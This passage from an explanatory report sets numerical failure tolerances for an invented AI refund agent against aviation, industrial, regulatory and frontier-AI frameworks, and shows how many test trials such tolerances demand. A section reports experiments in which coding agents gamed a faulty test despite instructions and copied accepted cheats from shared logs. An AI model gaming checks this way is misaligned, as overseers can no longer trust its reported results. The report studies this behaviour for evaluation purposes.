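Australian and British regulators require firms to set numerical tolerances, mostly in hours of disruption. Australia's operational risk standard, CPS 230, took effect in July 2025. It requires banks, insurers and pension funds to set, for each critical operation, the longest disruption they would tolerate, the most data they would accept losing, and the minimum service they would maintain during a disruption. British regulators require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important business service. This is the maximum tolerable disruption and must include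 a length of time. Both regimes apply whatever technology runs the service, so they cover AI agents without singling them out. Firms choose their own figures in both countries, although the Australian regulator can impose one if it finds a heightened risk or a material weakness.

A limit in hours works poorly for wrong answers. Suppose the refund company sets a tolerance of 24 hours of disruption to its refund service. A two-day crash would breach it, but an agent that ran all day and got every case wrong might not, because the service never stopped.

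But a time limit helps with faults that hit many cases at once. In the hypothetical refund operation, a garbled returns policy caused about 2,740 serious failures in a day and cost $5.5 million. If staff had found and fixed the fault within two hours, there would have been about 230 failures, costing roughly $460,000. That is still more than twice the year's budget for serious failures, but the company would be unlikely to need an emergency board meeting.

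### Aviation and industrial safety

Aircraft regulators do name a figure. Their guidance on rule 25.1309, which governs the systems of large aeroplanes in both the United States and Europe, sorts failure conditions by their effect and gives each class a maximum average rate:

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
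| Hazardous | Serious injury or death of a few people on board | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

The last figure came from a calculation much like the refund manager's. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a total of 1 in 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them:

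(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion flight hours

The total came from history rather than from a board, and the 100 was a round assumption, so one of the best-known numbers in safety engineering rests partly on a guess. That number applies to each failure condition separately, so the rate allowed for the whole aircraft is higher.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, is more general. It would apply, for example, to a system that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and its unit depends on how often the system has to act:

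| Level | System needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | System needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million hours |

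A company must decide how much risk to accept before it can choose one of these levels. Suppose a plant expects dangerous pressure once in 10 years, and its owners will tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2. The owners or their regulator must set the 5,000-year figure, just as the chief risk officer had to set the $500,000 loss budget.

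An agent's tolerance has to be in the same units as these figures before they can be compared. The refund agent's tolerance for severe failures is 1 in 10 million cases. At about 114 cases an hour, that allows one severe failure in about 88,000 hours, which is slightly too lax even for SIL 1. To match the aviation figure per hour, the agent could have only one severe failure in about 114 billion cases. The company has no reason to aim for this, since its severe failures cost $1,000,000 and don't kill anyone.

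### Why the engineers' numbers don't transfer to agents

Engineers combine tests with evidence about the design to support failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, because a billion hours of testing would take about 114,000 years. For example, if two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is about 1 in 10 billion. Tests and service records can support the figure for one pump, and engineers can then calculate the figure for both.

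The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers have to look for shared causes, such as a common power supply or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both pumps. The certification rules also forbid a design in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. IEC 61508 similarly limits the safety integrity level that a designer can claim for hardware without redundancy.

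Software doesn't fit this method. A bug is a design mistake, so every identical copy of a program contains it. DO-178C, the standard that aircraft makers follow for software, therefore gives no failure rates. It assigns software a level based on the worst thing the software could cause, and each level has objectives for the developers to meet. The strictest level has 71, including tracing requirements through to the code and testing that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome. DO-178C explicitly warns that meeting a level doesn't imply a failure rate.

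IEC 61508 treats software in much the same way, recommending techniques for each level. For every level except the lowest, its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults.

Aviation's figure of one in a billion was never a measured failure rate for software, and an agent is an unusually difficult kind of software. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "follow the returns policy" to particular lines of code in a language model. A second copy of the model is also a poor backup, since both may misread the same policy. The refund company can copy the engineers' severity classes and their practice of dividing up a total, but it can copy their evidence only for the ordinary software around the model, such as a program that blocks any payment above $500.

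### AI developers' safety frameworks

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers of the most capable AI models published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that none stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity.

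SaferAI's researchers graded each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% on one it partly addresses with few details, and 100% on one where it meets the highest standard. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

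These scores involve judgement, and SaferAI helped design the benchmark and write one of the frameworks, from the Emirati company G42. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company with strict internal limits could still score badly. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, too late for the study to include. The missing probabilities are firmer evidence than the percentages, because a reader can fairly easily check whether a document contains a probability.

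Some developers put numbers on severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. These figures don't set an acceptable frequency, just as pricing a severe refund failure at $1,000,000 doesn't establish whether one a century or one a week is acceptable.

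AI developers mainly use capability thresholds rather than probabilities. Each threshold describes something a model might become able to do, and the developer promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Most thresholds are vaguer. Many frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, without specifying how much help is meaningful.

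This approach is defensible because a developer can test before release whether a model gives useful instructions for an attack. The probability that somebody then carries out the attack depends on who gets access, what else they need and how good the defences are, and there is little data on any of these. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

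The developers' own explanations are shorter. Google DeepMind attaches no explicit acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, because it considers those thresholds exploratory. Meta hopes publishing its approach will encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. Cohere leaves out some risks, including AI systems that copy themselves, because it considers the methods for studying their likelihood immature.

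SaferAI replies that a developer accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes one down. A developer that judges its safeguards good enough has implicitly decided how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and outsiders can't examine that decision. A written tolerance would also make it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic (in the version of its policy that SaferAI graded) both allowed themselves to judge safeguards partly by what competitors do. The FSB warned banks in 2013 against basing limits strictly on comparisons with their peers.

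SaferAI's argument for numerical targets is convincing for safeguards, which developers can test. No framework contained a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate of 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The argument is less convincing for the probability of a catastrophe, because a developer could satisfy SaferAI with a number that nobody could check.

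The law may also discourage developers from committing to precise numbers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to keep the jailbreak rate below 1% would be easier for the state to enforce than a promise of "appropriate safeguards", because the developer's lawyers could dispute what "appropriate" means.

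### The EU code of practice

Developers of the most powerful models can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must explain in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from these models, is acceptable.

They normally do this by defining tiers of risk for each one. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. A developer may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself. It has to justify the tiers, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with developing or releasing the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

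The requirement that tiers be measurable should rule out the vaguest thresholds, but the code doesn't supply a rate or require developers to adopt one. It calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but these can be qualitative, so "unlikely but severe" could be enough. A company could sign and follow the code without ever stating what rate of catastrophes it would accept.

Neither the code nor the frameworks would help the refund company much, even if they contained many numbers. They deal with catastrophes far larger than a mistaken payment, and a model that is far below all their thresholds may still get 5% of refunds wrong. The company will have to use the tolerances it derived from its own loss budget and test whether the agent meets them.

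## How many trials it takes to show that a failure rate is low enough

A tolerance describes how often an agent may fail in the long run, but a test shows only how often it failed in a limited number of trials, the cases it handles as part of the test. Suppose the invented refund agent gets through 100 trials without a serious failure. An agent that had a serious failure in 1 of every 50 cases on average, which is 200 times the tolerance, would still have about a 13% chance of doing the same.

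### Tests with no failures

Suppose the agent fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* at the usual 95% confidence, the company needs enough trials that an agent with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small,

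*n* ≈ 3/*p*

The formula also works in reverse. A clean test of *n* trials gives an upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the result. For the refund agent's three tolerances, the company needs the following:

| Severity class | Tolerance | Trials needed, with no failures | Time the agent takes to handle that many real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
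| Minor | 1 in 100 | 299 | under 3 hours |
| Serious | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 11 days |
| Severe | 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 30 years |

The company could run thousands of copies of the agent at once, so it wouldn't have to wait 30 years. But it would need 30 million realistic refund cases and a way to judge every result. Even at 10 cents a trial (another invented figure), the test would cost $3 million, or 30 times what the loss budget allows for severe failures in a year.

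The 95% confidence level means that an agent outside the tolerance would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the chance that an agent with a clean test is within tolerance. If a company tested 100 agents that were all outside the tolerance, up to about five would pass, and all of those would still be outside it.

The confidence level need not be 95%. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of driverless cars for the research organisation RAND, mentions that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At 50% confidence, testing against the tolerance for serious errors takes only about 6,900 trials without such an error, but an agent right at the tolerance would pass half the time. At 99%, it takes about 46,000.

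### Tests with some failures

Real tests often contain failures, and then the company needs a more general formula. If the agent fails *k* times in *n* trials, the exact 95% upper bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over *i* = 0, 1, …, *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials fail. The left side is the chance that an agent with failure rate *p* would fail *k* times or fewer. When *k* = 0, it equals (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is the formula above. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, *k*+1, *n*−*k*) solves for *p*. The bound is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly, while the familiar "plus or minus" formula uses an approximation that is inaccurate when there are few failures.

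Each failure makes the test longer. To show that the agent is within the serious tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the company needs:

| Serious failures seen | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | about 105,100 |
| 12 | about 194,400 |

The company has to choose its row before the test starts. Suppose a manager plans 30,000 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 47,400 trials in the hope of seeing no more. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the tolerance now has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the manager is willing to extend the test again after a second failure, that chance rises further.

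### Good agents often fail the test

The zero-failure test needs the fewest trials, but it is very hard to pass. Suppose the agent's true rate of serious failures is 1 in 20,000, which is half the tolerance. In 30,000 trials it will have 1.5 serious failures on average. Its chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or 22%, so the company would hold back this acceptable agent almost four times out of five.

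An agent whose true failure rate is a tenth of the tolerance would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 580,000, or 58 times lower than the board's tolerance.

The power of the test is the chance that a good agent passes. To raise it, the company must run more trials and allow some failures. With about 194,400 trials and up to 12 serious failures allowed, the agent whose failure rate is half the tolerance passes 82% of the time, while an agent right at the tolerance passes only 5% of the time. This test is six and a half times as long and covers about ten weeks of the agent's normal workload. At five minutes per case, checking the results would keep about nine people busy for a year.

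### Within tolerance, outside it, or undetermined

An agent that fails the test may still be within its tolerance. To show that it is outside, the company needs a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest failure rate still compatible with the results. The agent is outside its tolerance if this lower bound is above the tolerance, and within it if the upper bound is below the tolerance. Otherwise the result is undetermined.

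| Verdict on the serious tolerance | Failures in 30,000 trials | Failures in 194,400 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Within tolerance | 0 | 0 to 12 |
| Undetermined | 1 to 6 | 13 to 27 |
| Outside tolerance | 7 or more | 28 or more |

The shorter test usually returns "undetermined" for any agent whose failure rate is near the tolerance. An agent with a failure rate of half the tolerance gets this result 78% of the time, and one with twice the tolerance gets it about 60% of the time. The shorter test shows that the second agent is outside the tolerance only 39% of the time, compared with about 97% for the longer test.

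Three failures in 30,000 trials is exactly the rate the tolerance allows, but an agent that fails at twice that rate would still have three or fewer failures about 15% of the time. A company that recognises only "pass" and "fail" will be tempted to treat the result as a pass anyway.

No test the company can afford can show that the agent's rate of severe failures is within tolerance, though one might show that the rate is too high. If the agent has no severe failures in 194,400 trials, the upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 65,000, which is 150 times the tolerance, so the verdict is undetermined. But a single severe failure would lead to a verdict that the agent is outside its tolerance, because an agent that met the tolerance would have only a 2% chance of a severe failure in that many trials.

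### Running the same task many times

All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. Test designers often break this condition by rerunning old tasks, because that costs less than writing new ones.

Suppose the company writes 300 refund tasks and runs each of them 100 times. It has 30,000 runs, apparently enough for the serious tolerance. But if the agent misreads a task once, it will probably misread it again. The within-task correlation measures how strong this tendency is. At 0, a failure on one run says nothing about the next run of the same task. At 1, every run of a task ends the same way. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent trials such a sample is worth:

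effective trials = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 30,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 600. Zero failures would then support an upper bound of about 1 in 200, fifty times weaker than the company thought. The formula is only a rough guide when failures are rare, but correlation between trials does weaken the evidence.

Repeating the same tasks more often doesn't help. With 1,000 runs of each task, the company would have 300,000 runs, still worth about 600 independent trials. It needs more tasks, since 30,000 different tasks run once each would be worth 30,000 independent trials. Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether the agent handles the same case consistently, but they don't measure how often it fails across different cases.

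Events in field data can cluster too. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions on which driverless test cars in California left autonomous mode between late 2017 and late 2019. If these events had been independent, with a rate that changed smoothly over time, the variance of the monthly counts would have roughly equalled their average. The variance was twice the average for Waymo and three times the average for Pony AI. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variance, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change.

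### Failures with a shared cause

A test can also miss a fault that affects many cases at once, such as the garbled returns policy that spoiled a whole day's refunds. If that happens once a year, the agent's failure rate is 27 times the tolerance, even if it makes no other serious errors. The chance of catching such a fault depends on how many days the test covers rather than how many cases. A 30,000-trial test on live cases lasts 11 days and has only a 3% chance of including the bad day, so the agent would pass 97% of the time.

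Agents can also pass failures on to one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so any correct program would fail it, and were told not to get around the test. They could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

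Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of their members' earlier work, and an automatic check labelled each submission in the file as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

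Catching cheats only partly deterred other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Warnings worked better when they came early. When honest agents warned the team chat about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat.

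Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which every agent could see the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents cheated 44% of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2% if they didn't. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

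These experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show that 94% of refund agents would copy a colleague's improper refund. But if the agents can read a shared log of approved cases, one bad refund that slips past an automatic check could become a precedent. A company that tests its agent alone, with an empty log, would then be measuring the wrong failure rate. And 256 agents that read one another's work are not 256 independent trials. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents, which brings the test closer to how companies will use the agents.

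### The old argument that testing can't show very low rates

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

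They considered two ways around the problem. One was to find and fix bugs, then extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other was redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million executions, and the majority answer wins. If the versions fail independently, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion executions. But Knight and Leveson had tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), is that some inputs are harder than others,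 so separate teams make mistakes in the same places. A refund company that uses a second AI model to check the first therefore has to measure how often both are wrong about the same case, rather than multiply their two failure rates.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. Such a system might be testable even at very low failure rates. For example, a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. The refund agent is somewhat like this, since its copies can run in parallel. However, Butler and Finelli add that somebody must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. That is probably the larger obstacle for an agent.

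Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other end and asked what a period of perfect operation proves. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance that it survives a further time *t* after running for time *t*₀ without failure is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After one clean year, the chance of a second is 50%, and the chance of ten more in a row is 9%. Even if the refund agent's severe failures were ten times as frequent as the tolerance allows, it would have a 37% chance of a clean first year, so a clean first year doesn't justify much trust in it.

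They also explain why fixing the fault isn't enough after a system fails its test. The repair may introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and the only way to rule that out seems to be another long period without failures. Testing and fixing has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first. In data from one command-and-control system, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

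*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest level, SIL 4. Another part of the standard recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Kalra and Paddock brought the argument to driverless cars. They took American drivers' record in 2013 as the benchmark and calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to match or beat it:

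| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% better, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. "Driving to Safety" concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". But the mileages for injuries and crashes are much lower than those for deaths, and the same cars could cover the ones in the table's first row in a month or two. As with the refund agent, whether testing is practical depends on the severity class.

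### Prior evidence can shorten the test

RAND calculated its figures as if nothing were known about the car before its first day of testing. A researcher who co-wrote the main Bayesian reply calls this unrealistic in a mailing-list post under the heading *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, since nobody would develop a vehicle "without abundant precautions" that give some confidence before it reaches the road. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results.

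When a test contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may be optimistic without justification. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, which does not require a fully specified prior. The assessor states only the failure rate ε that the designers aimed for, a confidence θ that they achieved it, and a floor below which no real system's failure rate could go. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with these statements gives the least favourable result.

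For a test with no failures, their theorem reduces to a short formula when the rates are small. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the company needs about

*n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) ÷ (*p* − ε)

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues set ε at a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who was 90% confident that the cars met this target would need 69 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers, instead of 275 million. An assessor who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

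The same formula gives these figures for the refund agent, if the target is 100 times better than each tolerance:

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the target | Clean trials for the serious tolerance | Clean trials for the severe tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 52,000 | about 52 million |
| 50% | about 30,000 | about 30 million |
| 90% | about 7,500 | about 7.5 million |

If the assessor starts out 50% confident that the failure rate is low enough, this prior barely changes the number of trials needed. At 95%, the formula gives zero trials, because the assessor already believes what the test was supposed to show. Most of the reduction in trials therefore comes from the prior, and the company has to be able to defend it.

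Such confidence is hard to justify for a language model. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simpler safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, on the track record of similar systems, and on simulations. In the refund operation, an ordinary program that blocks large payments could justify 90% confidence about one cause of severe failures, but a supplier's assurance that its new model is very reliable would not be enough. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of track records in general. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds in the eleventh is 11/12, or about 92%. That leaves about an 8% chance that the new system is not ultra-reliable.

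The method also requires much more testing once failures appear. After 43 deaths, a number consistent with a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues would require 79 billion miles to confirm that claim, compared with 5 billion under RAND's method. No amount of driving without failures can support a claim of a failure rate below the target ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the rate is that low.

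Changing the system can require more trials. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles and its maker releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, which is more than the original version needed. Companies replace AI models often, so a refund manager may face this problem several times a year. Pan and colleagues say that the evidence in a reliability case expires when the model, its reference documents or its tools change.

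Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. A company whose agent decides refunds should therefore record whether each error was a wrongful refusal or a wrongful payment.

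### What driverless fleets have shown since

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By September 2026 the same project, now called Waymo, had reached 271 million miles with no driver. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company counted 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo put the reduction at 82%. Together these figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a gap too large for chance to explain.

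Waymo claims an even larger reduction of 95% for serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). It is harder to show that the death rate is low enough. Even if nobody had died in those 271 million miles, the fleet would still be just short of the 275 million required by RAND's simplest test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

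With this much data, the main uncertainty is how to compare Waymo with human drivers, not the number of miles. Waymo calculated its own results, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found fewer crashes. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a 68% difference, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The result also varies by city, and Austin is the exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a reliability figure applies to a system in a particular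 environment, and that nobody knew how to carry it over to another.

Driverless cars eventually drove enough to produce good evidence about injuries, but they did much of that driving with passengers aboard, and the evidence came after the decision to let them on the road. The evidence also covers many versions of the software, some presumably worse than the current one.

The refund company could likewise count failures in real cases. It would take a few months to test the agent against the serious tolerance, but 30 years to test it against the severe one. If a supplier pooled failure records from 100 companies of the same size that used its refund agent, it would have the 30 million cases needed for the severe tolerance in under four months. The companies would have to agree on what counts as a severe failure, and each would have to check whether the pooled failure rate applied under its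 own returns policy.

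## What agent evaluations measure and how far their figures can be trusted

Before paying for 30,000 trials of its own, the refund company will probably look at published evaluations of AI agents. There are many, and one of the standard tests involves refunds. But most evaluations report an average success rate on a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, and even a perfect score on so few tasks would be far from enough to show that an agent meets most of the company's tolerances.

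### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how dependably agents behave as well as how often they succeed. The Princeton University group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All three companies have since released more advanced models.

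The evaluation used two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. GAIA tests general assistants on 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, the agent talks to a customer, looks up information in a database, and issues refunds or changes or cancels bookings. The original benchmark has 50 airline tasks, but the evaluation used only 26 because the other 24 contained errors.

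Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its "temperature" (the deliberate randomness in its output) to zero, so any variation between runs had to come from other sources, such as small rounding differences on busy servers. They also reworded every task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data that tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

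They then scored each agent on four dimensions, which they took from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with rewording, faults and new formats | Success rate under the change ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
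| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

An agent gets a consistency of 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. If it succeeds in three of the five, it gets 0.04. The full consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions but leaves out safety, because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%.

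Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Surprisingly, most agents handled broken tools well, but some still did worse when a customer's request was merely reworded. Newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely. On GAIA, however, it got no better at distinguishing the tasks they had failed from those they had solved, which would matter to a company that wanted to use an agent's confidence to decide which cases go to a person.

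The safety results on τ-bench are the most relevant to the refund company. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But the most common violation for every model was an incorrect charge or refund.

The safety score is hard to use with a loss budget. It gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Over 100 tasks, an agent with four low-severity violations therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent with one high-severity violation. At the refund company's invented prices, the first agent's violations would cost $80 and the second's might cost $1,000,000.

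Consistency of outcomes is a useful measure for mediocre agents, but it adds little information about an agent accurate enough to handle the company's refunds. Under the formula used by Rabanser and colleagues, an agent's average consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is its accuracy. At 60% accuracy the minimum is 0.04, so scores can vary widely. At 99%, the lowest accuracy that the tolerance for minor failures allows, the minimum is 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues expect the objection that reliability is just capability under another name, since a perfect agent is also perfectly consistent. They reply that this holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it, but their formula suggests that the objection matters well before that limit.

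The paper reports other limits of the study. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might give different results. An AI model judged the safety violations, and the choice of metrics was partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

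### What 130 clean runs would prove

Suppose an agent completed all 26 τ-bench tasks five times without a failure, though the models in the study fell far short of this. If those 130 runs were independent, the previous section's method for tests with no failures would give an upper confidence bound of about 2.3% on the failure rate.

But if repeated runs of a task always end the same way, the effective sample size is only 26, the number of tasks, and the bound is about 11%.

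| Severity class | Tolerance | 130 clean runs, if independent | If the 26 tasks are the true sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 100 | 2.3 times too high | 11 times too high |
| Serious | 1 in 10,000 | about 230 times too high | about 1,100 times too high |
| Severe | 1 in 10 million | about 230,000 times too high | about 1.1 million times too high |

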